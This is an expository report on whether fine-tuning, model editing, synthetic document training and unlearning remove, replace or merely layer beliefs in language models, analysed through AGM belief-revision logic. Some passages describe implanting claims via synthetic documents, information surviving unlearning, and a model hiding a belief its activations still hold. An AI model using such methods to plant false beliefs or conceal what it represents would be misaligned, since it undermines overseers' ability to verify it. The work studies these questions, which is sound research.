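# Does fine-tuning a language model remove a belief or add a contradictory one?

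## What it means to change a belief in a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a well-trained model gives "Paris" most of the probability. This prediction depends on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, and not on a fact that a programmer typed in. Developers set the weights during pre-training by running a very large collection of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to make the actual next token more probable.

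While a language model answers a question, its weights stay fixed, but each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes how each layer adds two contributions to a token's list, one from attention, which carries over information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the final layer's list for the last token. Researchers can read the activations to check whether anything inside the model still represents Paris as correct when the output is "Rome".

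If a developer trains such a model further, until it answers "Rome" whenever someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, three outcomes are possible. The training may have removed the belief about Paris without putting a coherent one in its place, so that the model says "Rome" to the trained question but has no settled answer when someone asks how to walk to the tower from the Louvre. It may have replaced Paris with Rome everywhere, in which case the model should reply that the walk is over a thousand kilometres. Or it may have produced layering, where the model answers "Rome" to the direct question but still places the tower in Paris in other contexts, such as when someone requests a weekend itinerary. Logicians distinguish giving up a belief (contraction) from adopting a new one while keeping the whole set consistent (revision), and fine-tuning does not guarantee either.

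A developer who corrects an outdated fact needs to replace the old belief, because layering a new one over it leaves the error in place for users who phrase the question differently. Such corrections have been studied less than it appears. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that almost all evaluations turn true answers into false ones, as the Eiffel Tower example does, even though earlier work had found it easier to inject a falsehood than to correct a mistake.

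Developers need to remove private, copyrighted or hazardous information from a model, not just teach it a new answer. If the information remains in the model, someone may still extract it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the legal pressure on developers. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though OpenAI later overturned the decision in court, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a method for deleting information from models, warns that passing current benchmarks does not prove that the information is unrecoverable.

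Developers also want to rely on the beliefs they have trained into a model. In experiments published in May 2026, Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on generated documents consistent with its written principles for Claude. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour in test scenarios unlike the training data. How far developers can rely on such a result depends on whether older dispositions survive in untested contexts.

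### Four kinds of training and three scores

Fine-tuning is further gradient training of a model on a chosen set of texts. In the running example, the developer supplies the question and the answer "Rome", and each training step shifts the weights slightly to make "Rome" more probable.

Knowledge editing targets a specific fact, and many methods directly compute a change to a few weight matrices. Meng and colleagues' Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) alters a single matrix in a middle layer so that the activations for the subject's name lead to the new answer.

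Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on documents that presuppose a claim. A language model writes a large number of news articles, textbooks and papers of this kind, and the developer fine-tunes the target model on them as if they were ordinary pre-training text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 documents per claim, each with a tag at the start, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tags and the web pages, the model brought up the new claim when answering unrelated questions.

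Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain data. Xu and colleagues define the strict standard as producing the same distribution of weights as retraining from scratch without those data. Most methods only lower the model's performance on the unwanted material while maintaining its performance on the rest. Xu and colleagues also distinguish unlearning from suppression and knowledge editing. Suppression blocks an output but may leave the underlying influence recoverable. Knowledge editing replaces an association, and in their view it supports a claim of removal only to the extent that researchers have tested for what remains of the old one.

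Researchers who edit language models usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and edit it by replacing the object. Hase and colleagues observe that, in practice, this changes the model's output for one prompt, and any effect on other prompts depends on generalisation.

Three scores have become standard for judging an edit. Efficacy is the rate at which the model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used in the edit. Generalisation is the same rate for paraphrases of that prompt. Locality is the degree to which unrelated answers stay the same. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) uses "reliability" for efficacy, and Meng and colleagues use "specificity" for locality. Meng and colleagues measured all three on GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, using false statements such as a wrong profession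 for Pierre Curie. They tested locality with neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true. For example, after an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The scores are percentages of cases passed.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
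| The same, with a limit on weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain fine-tuning carried the new answer over to most of the neighbours, so the model would tend to place the Louvre in Rome as well. Limiting how much the weights could change mostly preserved the neighbours' original answers, but on about half of the paraphrases the new answer did not become more likely than the old one. The efficacy scores alone did not reveal either failure.

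Even the scores in ROME's row don't show whether the edit removed the old belief. A case counts as passed when the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so the old belief may still be there. The paraphrases are also close to the original prompt. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which follows the same protocol, specifies that they keep the same linguistic form. None of the three scores measures how the model answers questions about what would follow if the tower were in Rome.

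### Whether a model has beliefs to change

All of this assumes that the model has beliefs. Hase and colleagues treat whether it does as an open problem, and compare viewing a language model as an agent, as a simulator of agents, and as a database.

An agent has a single set of beliefs and some commitment to keeping them true and consistent. If a model is an agent, it is at fault for contradicting itself when it answers "Rome" in one conversation and "Paris" in the next to the same question. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that storing information is not enough for a model to have beliefs. A reader can learn from a dictionary, or learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong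 with imagining something false. By that test, a model that has only been pre-trained has no beliefs, even if it represents the world in detail, because its internal states are correct when they help to predict text, whether or not they are true.

Hase and colleagues reach a different conclusion about models that developers have also trained on human ratings of their answers. If the raters reward truthfulness, representing the truth can become part of the function of the model's internal states. Such models could therefore have beliefs, though Hase and colleagues concede that nobody knows to what extent they do. This still leaves a problem for editing, because the training that is supposed to turn internal states into beliefs rewards truth, while a typical edit to "Rome" only makes a string of text more probable.

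On the simulator view, a model trained on the writing of millions of people has learned to imitate speakers, and beliefs belong to whichever speaker it is imitating. The answers "Paris" and "Rome" may then come from different simulated speakers without the model contradicting itself, just as a novelist can write characters who disagree. An edit that consists of a sentence with no stated speaker doesn't specify whose belief should change.

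In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pre-trained model into a chat assistant, refines one character among many, which they call the Assistant. They consider it risky to ascribe beliefs to the underlying model but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant. They also expect training to make the model more like the sort of speaker who would have given the trained answer. In one of their examples, a model trained on archaic bird names later output the claim that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. By the same logic, training a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome could teach it that the Assistant is careless or joking, and nothing about the tower.

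*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested how far a model trained to play a character comes to hold that character's beliefs. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 question-and-answer pairs for each of 15 historical characters, including Darwin. The models adopted the identities almost perfectly. The researchers then used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to tell true statements from false ones. They applied it to false claims that the character would have accepted. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, fine-tuning raised the claims' scores by only 0.05. When challenged with "Are you sure?", the models stood by the claims 14 percent of the time. With a more intensive form of character training, the scores rose by 0.12 and the models stood by the claims 62 percent of the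 time.

We would expect a simulator to produce the weaker result, but an agent that knows it is acting would produce it too. The stronger result suggests that the line between a character's beliefs and the model's own can shift with the amount and kind of training. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model takes it to be true.

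Keeping a database consistent is the job of the people who maintain it. If it returns "Paris" to one query and "Rome" to another, they have left two conflicting entries, and they are responsible for finding all such conflicts. Edited language models resemble a database in one respect. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same fact with Seattle as the subject, so changing both takes two edits. Hase and colleagues object to the database view, arguing that training on human ratings gives a model aims beyond storage, including truthfulness.

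How we interpret a failed edit depends partly on which of these views we take. When a model outputs "Rome" for the trained question and "Paris" for a related one, Hase and colleagues see three possible causes: the editing method was poor, the model cannot keep its beliefs consistent, or it is reproducing its training text without aiming at consistency. The usual tests do not distinguish between these causes.

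Even if the agent view is fully correct, training does not require a model to revise its other beliefs when it receives new information, because pre-training uses a fixed collection of text and human raters supply a fixed set of judgements. Hase and colleagues therefore see little reason to expect a few gradient steps on "Rome" to cause anything like reconsideration. They accept that models may have some ability to revise their beliefs, since other researchers have found that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative.

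### A working definition of belief

Philosophers disagree about human belief in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes representationalists, who think a believer must have an internal representation of the proposition that plays the right role in thought, and dispositionalists, who think belief is a matter of the person's pattern of actual and potential behaviour. Someone who believes a proposition will typically assent to it, show surprise if it turns out false, accept its implications when shown them, and rely on it when making plans.

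In this report, a model believes a claim to the extent that it is stably disposed, across contexts, to answer, reason and act as if the claim were true. This dispositional definition suits the question because experimenters can test for belief without first deciding what a model is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defines belief similarly, saying that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. Under the dispositional definition, a model does not believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome if it answers "Rome" to one question about the tower's location but plans every trip to see it around Paris.

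Recent evidence suggests that such dispositions exist. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases from kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons; for weak models, they did much worse. The result shows that capable models can have beliefs in the working sense. It doesn't show that training can replace one belief with another, because the study tested uncertain judgements in unedited models.

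The definition leaves several questions open, including which contexts count. A model that writes a story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has not changed its belief about where the tower is. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, which can make it hard to tell fiction from belief by looking at a model's outputs.

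The definition also doesn't settle who the believer is. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which reasoning the model had just produced, so two conversations with the same weights can differ in belief. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) accept that simultaneous conversations with one persona may hold contradictory beliefs, and find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. If they are right, answering "Paris" in one conversation and "Rome" in another is weaker evidence of layering than giving both answers in a single conversation.

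Degrees of belief are hard to measure because a model can express them in two ways. It can express 80 percent confidence by giving "Rome" a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability of 1 to the sentence "Rome, I am 80 percent sure". Hase and colleagues warn that an edit may change one without changing the other.

Concealment is the hardest case for any dispositional account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps the opinion private. Training that penalises the word "Paris" could have a similar effect on a model, which would answer "Rome" every time while its activations still distinguished the true city from the false one. Testing the model only with questions would then suggest that training had replaced the belief, until someone found a prompt that made the model answer "Paris".

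## The logic of giving up a belief: contraction, recovery and minimal change

To tell whether training has removed a belief or added a contradictory one, we need an exact account of what giving up a belief involves. The standard account, known as AGM after its authors' initials, comes from *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces it to computer scientists' search for procedures for updating databases and philosophers' research into what rationality requires of someone who changes their mind. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, still describe it as the dominant approach.

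AGM describes an ideally rational agent. Nobody built language models to follow its rules, and people break them too, but AGM defines removal and replacement precisely enough for us to compare both with what training does.

### Belief sets and three kinds of change

The theory represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences, K. Cn(A) is the set of all sentences that follow logically from a set of sentences A. K is a belief set if it contains everything that follows from it, or K = Cn(K). An agent who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France therefore believes that the tower is in France, and also that the tower is in France or the Moon is made of cheese. No real agent has thought of everything that follows from their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer is that a belief set contains what the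 agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has noticed.

In the formulas below, ¬p means "not p", p ∧ q means "p and q", p ∨ q means "p or q, or both", and p → q means "if p, then q". This "if" is weaker than the everyday one, because p → q is true whenever p is false or q is true, even if p and q are unrelated.

Expansion adds a sentence p and its consequences to K and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K − p, gives up p without adopting ¬p, which leaves the agent with no opinion about p. Revision, K * p, adopts p and gives up whatever would make the result inconsistent. Gärdenfors (1992) points out in *Belief Revision* that logic provides a formula for expansion but not for contraction or revision. AGM instead lays down postulates, conditions that any rational contraction or revision must meet.

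### The six basic postulates for contraction

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K − p = Cn(K − p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Inclusion | K − p ⊆ K | Contraction adds no beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K − p = K | If the agent did not believe p, nothing changes. |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K − p | The agent no longer believes p, unless p is a logical truth. |
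| Recovery | K ⊆ (K − p) + p | Adding p back restores every original belief. |
| Extensionality | If (p ↔ q) ∈ Cn(∅), then K − p = K − q | Giving up logically equivalent sentences has the same result. |

Success does not apply to logical truths, such as "the tower is in Paris or it is not", because these follow from any set of sentences, including the empty set ∅. Vacuity and recovery express the principle of minimal change, that an agent should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible.

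Recovery has attracted the most criticism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records doubts about success and inclusion. Success requires that an agent can give up any belief except a logical truth, yet some people hold beliefs that nothing could make them give up. Inclusion allows no new beliefs into the contracted set, although people usually stop believing something because they have learned something else.

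Extensionality requires the result of a contraction to depend on a sentence's content, not its wording. Revision has a matching postulate, which ROME violates because it needs one edit to change "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and another to change "Seattle is where the Space Needle is."

### Why something else has to go

Let p be "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and q "The Eiffel Tower is in France", and let K consist of p, p → q and everything that follows from them. An agent who wants to give up q cannot just delete it, because p and p → q together imply q, so closure would restore it. The agent must also give up at least one of those two beliefs. If it gives up p, it no longer believes that the tower is in Paris, but still believes that if the tower is in Paris, it is in France. If it gives up p → q instead, it still believes that the tower is in Paris, but no longer concludes that it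 is in France. Both results are consistent and neither contains q, so logic alone does not determine which belief to give up.

Gärdenfors gives a similar example in which someone believes that all European swans are white and then finds a black swan from Sweden in a trap. After choosing to give up the generalisation, this person still has to decide how much of it to keep. The old beliefs also included "All European swans except this one are white" and the more cautious "All European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white".

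We can find every option in the tower example by listing the possibilities. The tower could be in both Paris and France, in Paris but not France, in France but not Paris (in Lyon, for instance), or in neither. K allows only the first. To give up q, the agent must also allow at least one possibility in which the tower is not in France.

| Possibilities the agent now also allows | Strongest belief that remains |
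|---|---|
| Paris but not France | p: the tower is in Paris |
| Neither Paris nor France | p ↔ q: the tower is in Paris if and only if it is in France |
| Both of these | q → p: if the tower is in France, it is in Paris |

### How to choose what to give up

The first two rows of the table give the largest subsets of K that do not imply q, which logicians call remainders. An agent that always keeps a single remainder loses as little as possible, but Gärdenfors cites a proof that every revision that contradicts an old belief then leaves the agent with an opinion on everything. Someone who learned that the tower is not in Paris would also acquire a firm view on how many people were visiting it at noon. The opposite policy is to keep only what all the remainders share, as in the table's last row. Revision then leaves only the new sentence and its consequences, so the same person would forget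 everything else they knew.

Alchourrón and colleagues proposed a compromise, partial meet contraction. A selection function picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the agent retains the sentences common to all of them. They proved that an operation satisfies the six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction for some selection function. The postulates therefore do not determine which remainders are best.

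Gärdenfors and Makinson later based the choice on epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in reasoning and inquiry. An agent that has to give up beliefs gives up the less entrenched ones first. A law of nature, for example, is normally more entrenched than a single observation because it explains more. Under their rule, an agent that gives up q keeps a belief β exactly when q < (q ∨ β), where a < b means that b is more entrenched than a.

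In the tower example, the rule determines which beliefs the agent keeps once we have a ranking. The sentence q ∨ (p → q) is equivalent to p → q, so the conditional survives if it is more entrenched than q. The belief p survives if p ∨ q is more entrenched than q. They cannot both survive, because q is equivalent to (p → q) ∧ (p ∨ q), and a conjunction is as entrenched as the less entrenched of its two parts. If the conditional ranks above p ∨ q, which is plausible for a fact about where Paris is, the agent keeps the conditional and gives up p. If the conditional and p ∨ q rank equally, the agent gives up both p and the conditional.

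Almeida and Casals observe that AGM offers little guidance on how to obtain the ordering, and that computing an exact revision is intractable in the worst case. A developer who trains a model to answer "Rome" specifies the new answer but doesn't rank what the model should give up to accommodate it.

### From giving up a belief to replacing it

AGM constructs revision from contraction and expansion. To come to believe that the tower is not in Paris, an agent first gives up the belief that it is, and then adds the new sentence:

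K * ¬p = (K − p) + ¬p

The Levi identity defines revising by a sentence r as contracting by ¬r and then adding r. Suppose r is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The agent's belief set K contains ¬r because the agent believes that the tower is in Paris and that no building stands in two cities. The agent must give up one of those two beliefs before adding r, so on this definition every replacement includes a removal. Fine-tuning on "Rome" specifies the addition, but whether anything corresponding to the contraction also happens is an empirical question.

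The Harper identity runs in the other direction and defines contraction from revision:

K − p = K ∩ (K * ¬p)

To find what remains after an agent gives up p, we imagine the agent becoming convinced of ¬p and keep the old beliefs that would survive. Schulte's *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?* gives the example of an agent who believes that one object is on a table and a second is not. If the agent learns that the second is there too, the belief about the first survives. That belief is therefore what remains when the agent gives up the belief about the second object without coming to believe the opposite.

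In AGM revision, the agent always accepts the new sentence, however strong the evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes alternatives, including semi-revision, in which the agent weighs the new sentence against its old beliefs and may reject it. An agent that had read millions of pages placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris might reasonably reject a few sentences placing it in Rome.

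The encyclopedia also distinguishes revision, which responds to new information about the world, from update, which responds to a change in the world. Learning that the tower has always been in Rome would require us to change our beliefs about old photographs of Paris, but learning that engineers moved it there last year would not. A developer who corrects an outdated fact wants an update, so the old belief should survive as a belief about the past.

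### The dispute over recovery

Recovery requires that every belief β in K is also in (K − p) + p. That set contains β exactly when β follows from K − p together with p, which is true exactly when p → β follows from K − p alone. Since K − p already contains everything that follows from it, recovery holds exactly when K − p contains p → β for every β in K. All these conditionals were in K before the contraction, because β implies p → β.

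In the tower example, where the agent gives up q and may lose p, the conditional is q → p, and it survives in every row of the table. An agent who stops believing that the tower is in France therefore still believes that if it is in France, it is in Paris. If the agent is then told that the tower is in France after all, the agent concludes that it is in Paris without considering other French cities, such as Lyon.

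Recovery is sometimes reasonable. Someone who briefly doubts that they have a dollar in their pocket and then finds it goes back to believing what they believed before. But Sven Ove Hansson, who has criticized the postulate since *Belief contraction without recovery* (1991), devised cases in which it gives the wrong result. In the best known, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). The reader then learns that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child (s ∨ d). Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should now believe s ∨ d and nothing more specific. But recovery requires the reader to have kept the conditional (s ∨ d) → (s ∧ d), "if Cleopatra had a child, she had both a son and a daughter", so they also return to believing that she had both, even though their only source for that was the novel.

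The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another case, in which the belief I add later differs from the one I gave up. I believe that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. I then give up the belief that he is a criminal, so I must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Recovery preserves the belief that if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer. When I learn that he is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, I have to conclude that he is a mass murderer.

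Makinson replied that such examples rely on information a belief set does not contain. We find the Cleopatra conditional absurd because we know that the reader believed it only because of the novel. A belief set records which sentences an agent accepts, but not why. Without the reasons, we have no ground for treating this conditional as less worth keeping than any other belief. Makinson thus defends recovery as a rule for belief sets, but he also accepts that it can fail for agents whose beliefs depend on one another for support.

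Another defence of recovery is that minimal change is hard to state without it. A natural substitute is core-retainment, under which an agent may discard a belief only if that belief helps in some way to imply the sentence being given up. On belief sets, this weaker-sounding condition still implies recovery. The conditional q → p can never help to imply q, because in classical logic any set that implies q with the conditional already implies q without it. The agent therefore may not discard the conditional. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* takes this result as a reason to restore faith in the postulate.

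The Harper identity also implies recovery. If β is in K, then so is p → β. The revised set K * ¬p also contains p → β, because a conditional with a false first part is true. The conditional is therefore in the overlap of the two sets, which is K − p. So anyone who rejects recovery must also reject the Harper identity. Schulte proves that, under mild assumptions, recovery implies the Harper identity too.

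Bonanno (2023) argues in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* that whether recovery is reasonable depends on what contraction represents. If the agent supposes that p is false only for the sake of argument, it is natural to return to the original beliefs when the supposition ends. If the agent has really changed their mind, recovery is open to question. Training meant to remove information from a model belongs to the second case. Developers can retrain the model on part of that information to see whether the rest returns.

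The dispute matters much less for replacement. Gärdenfors reports that a contraction satisfying the other five postulates but not recovery still yields a revision that satisfies all six basic postulates for revision. The agent adds ¬p in the second step of the Levi identity, and ¬p implies every conditional p → β, so it makes no difference whether the contraction kept those conditionals. Two agents can therefore agree on every revision but differ in what they would believe if they gave up p without replacing it.

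### Contraction without recovery

Makinson (1987), in *On the status of the postulate of recovery*, introduced the term withdrawal for operations that satisfy the five postulates other than recovery. These five alone are too permissive, because an agent who gave up every belief except the logical truths whenever it had to give up any belief would satisfy all of them. Anyone who drops recovery therefore needs another way to limit how much the agent gives up.

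Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, start from the fact that AGM already departs from minimal loss when several remainders tie. They propose treating equally plausible possibilities alike throughout. When an AGM agent gives up q, it newly allows only possibilities in which q is false. In severe withdrawal, the agent allows every possibility at least as plausible as the most plausible one in which q is false. For example, an agent who believes a tower is in Paris might give up the belief that it is in France. If a tower in Lyon is as plausible as a tower outside France, the agent allows both, and later learning that the tower is in France does not restore the belief that it is in Paris.

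Severe withdrawal has a simpler rule in terms of entrenchment: β survives the loss of q exactly when q < β. But for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, either one is less entrenched than the other or they tie, so giving up at least one of them always removes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal allows this for at most one of the two. Rott and Pagnucco call this property a "bitter pill" and accept it for the sake of their principles. In a language model, it would appear as a failure of locality.

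The semi-contraction in Fermé's *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1998) removes less. It performs two AGM contractions and keeps only the beliefs that survive both. One contraction removes the target sentence, and the other removes the conditional that would bring back an unwanted belief. Suppose the agent gives up q (the tower is in France) by dropping p (the tower is in Paris) and keeping p → q. The second contraction then removes q → p. Only p → q remains, the fact that a tower in Paris is in France, so the agent can learn that the tower is in France without concluding that it is in Paris.

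*Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2016) reports a proposal by Lindström and Rabinowicz that any reasonable contraction lies between AGM contraction and severe withdrawal. Fermé, Garapa and Nayak (2024) develop a family of such intermediate operations, which they call ring withdrawals. Logicians have not agreed on a replacement for recovery in belief sets, so AGM does not provide one undisputed standard for judging whether a belief has been removed from a model.

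### Belief bases

The Cleopatra conditional causes trouble because it was in the belief set only as a consequence of other beliefs. A belief base avoids this problem by listing only the sentences that an agent holds independently, without closing the list under logical consequence. Changes apply to the list, and a derived belief is lost when the remaining sentences no longer imply it.

If the base in the tower example is {p, p → q}, the largest subsets that do not imply q are {p} and {p → q}. An agent who keeps {p → q} and later learns q has the base {p → q, q}, which does not imply p. Recovery rightly fails, because q → p was never in the base and so contraction did not preserve it. In the Cleopatra case, contraction empties the base {s, d}, and adding s ∨ d restores only the belief that she had a child.

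Minimal change still applies to bases. Hansson's relevance postulate allows a sentence to be removed from the base only if it helped imply the sentence being given up. As the tower example shows, contraction on a base can satisfy relevance without satisfying recovery, whereas core-retainment forces recovery on a belief set.

Two agents can also hold the same beliefs on different bases and then react differently to the same news. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's base contains these as two separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the first and the belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, while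 Bob now expects her not to.

A language model might resemble either of them. If it stores "the tower is in Paris" and "the tower is in France" as separate facts, training it to say "Rome" could leave its belief about the country unchanged, as with Abe. If it derives the country from the city, that belief should change to Italy. Its answers before the training would be the same in both cases. If the model still says "France" after the training, it may have held that belief independently, so it hasn't necessarily kept a hidden belief in Paris.

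### Holding a belief and its negation

Suppose an agent believes p and adds ¬p without removing anything. The new belief set, K + ¬p, contains everything that follows from p and ¬p together. Let m be "The Moon is made of cheese". p entails p ∨ m, and p ∨ m together with ¬p entails m. The same argument works for any other sentence, so K + ¬p contains every sentence in the language, a result logicians call explosion.

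Explosion also makes the damage irreparable. The only inconsistent belief set is the whole language, so an agent with contradictory beliefs about the Eiffel Tower has the same belief set as one with contradictory beliefs about Cleopatra. No later contraction of that set could restore what each agent believed before.

Edited language models do not behave this way. ROME edits, for example, barely lowered GPT-2 XL's locality score. If such a model holds both "Paris" and "Rome", a single classically closed belief set does not describe it correctly.

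A belief base can contain both p and ¬p, and it is then a different base from one that contains q and ¬q instead. An inconsistent base still implies every sentence, so the agent avoids explosion only by not drawing all the consequences. For instance, an agent who looks up one entry at a time would never combine p with ¬p. The agent can later restore consistency by removing either p or ¬p, which leaves the other sentences unchanged.

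Belief bases therefore allow a second way to revise. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls internal revision, the agent follows the Levi identity: it gives up the old belief, has no opinion in between, and then adds the new one. In external revision, the agent adds the new belief first, holds both, and then gives up the old one. This order is useless with a belief set, because the first step already erases the distinction between what the agent believed and what it didn't. If fine-tuning adds "Rome" to something like a belief base and nothing then removes "Paris", only the first step of an external revision has happened.

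An agent can also hold both beliefs without contradiction in any one context. It would then have several belief sets, each consistent and closed under consequence, and the situation would determine which one governs its answers. One set would contain "Rome" and all that follows from it, and another would contain "Paris" and its consequences. No context contains both, so no explosion follows. Such a model could correctly work out how far the tower is from the Colosseum when asked directly about its location, and then plan a weekend in Paris around it. Layering requires either this kind of division or an unclosed base. With a base, "Paris" and "Rome" can conflict on a single question, whereas with separate belief sets each answer should come with its own consequences.

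## How removal, replacement and layering can be told apart in a model

Each AGM postulate compares an agent's beliefs before and after a change, so an experimenter can test a model against it by asking the same questions before and after training. Suppose a developer trains a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The table shows what to expect if the training removed the belief that the tower is in Paris, replaced it, or layered the new answer over it.

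| Property | Test | Removal | Replacement | Layering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Does the model still assert or imply "Paris"? | Never, and it does not assert "Rome" either | Never, and it asserts "Rome" | In some contexts |
| Extensionality | Ask for the location in equivalent wordings | No settled answer in any wording | "Rome" in every wording | The city can change with the wording |
| Closure | Ask what follows, such as the length of the walk from the Louvre | No answer that relies on a city | Over a thousand kilometres | Sometimes a short walk |
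| Inclusion | Look for beliefs that the model did not have before | None | "Rome" and its consequences | "Rome" and perhaps some consequences |
| Recovery | Train the model on "Paris" again and see what else returns | Everything under AGM, less on rival accounts | Possibly everything | Everything, after very little training |
| Minimal change | Compare the answers to all other questions | Only beliefs that helped to imply "Paris" change | Only beliefs that conflict with "Rome" change | Few old beliefs change |

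The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats replacing a belief p with q as a distinct operation, K[p/q]. The result must contain q and must not contain p, unless q implies p. Efficacy scores don't test whether p is gone, so a model that has layered q over p can score 100 percent.

A strict test of extensionality needs two models, each trained on a different wording of the same claim. Asking one trained model about both wordings tests closure, because equivalent sentences follow from each other.

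A failure of closure is weaker evidence of layering than it looks, because closure can fail without any conflict between beliefs. Suppose we count a model as believing anything to which it gives a probability of at least 0.75. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) gives an example with four equally likely possibilities and two claims, each of which rules out a different possibility. Each claim has a probability of 0.75, so the model believes both. The claims are consistent, but their 0.25 chances of being false add up, so the probability that both are true is only 0.5, too low for the model to believe their conjunction.

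Experimenters can allow for accumulated doubt, because the probability that two claims are both true is at least the sum of their probabilities minus 1. If a model assigns 0.95 to "The tower is in Rome" and 0.95 to "Rome is in Italy", coherence requires it to assign at least 0.90 to "The tower is in Italy". If it assigns 0.30, accumulated doubt cannot explain the shortfall, although the model may just have failed to combine the two claims.

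Recovery is the hardest row to interpret, because old beliefs can also return after a genuine replacement. As Almeida and Casals note, the original AGM postulates don't say how a change should depend on earlier changes. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates for sequences of revisions. According to one of them, if a later sentence s contradicts an earlier sentence r, the agent should end up as if it had learned only s:

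(K * r) * s = K * s

Let r be "The tower is in Rome" and s be "The tower is in Paris and not in Rome". The original belief set K already contained s, so K * s is K, and an agent who accepts r and then s regains every original belief. A full return of the original beliefs is therefore compatible with replacement. Layering would be the better explanation if the beliefs returned after much less training than a new fact normally needs, but AGM does not measure how much effort a revision takes.

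To judge whether a change is minimal, the experimenter needs a standard of comparison. AGM's standard is the original set of beliefs, whereas the strict standard for unlearning is a model retrained without the deleted texts. *Position* (2026) points out that if those texts contributed to a capability, a properly unlearned model must lose that capability too. A method designed to preserve the capability may be useful, but it is suppression or editing, not unlearning. The retraining standard can also require less than AGM contraction does. A model retrained without any sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris might still work out the city from descriptions of the view from Montmartre, in which case unlearning would be complete even though the belief remained.

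### Suspension of judgement

After a contraction, the agent suspends judgement. In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026), Alice believes that a claim is false until Bob announces that it might be true. She then readmits the possibilities she had ruled out, and believes neither the claim nor its negation. In this logic, she doesn't have to decide how likely each possibility is.

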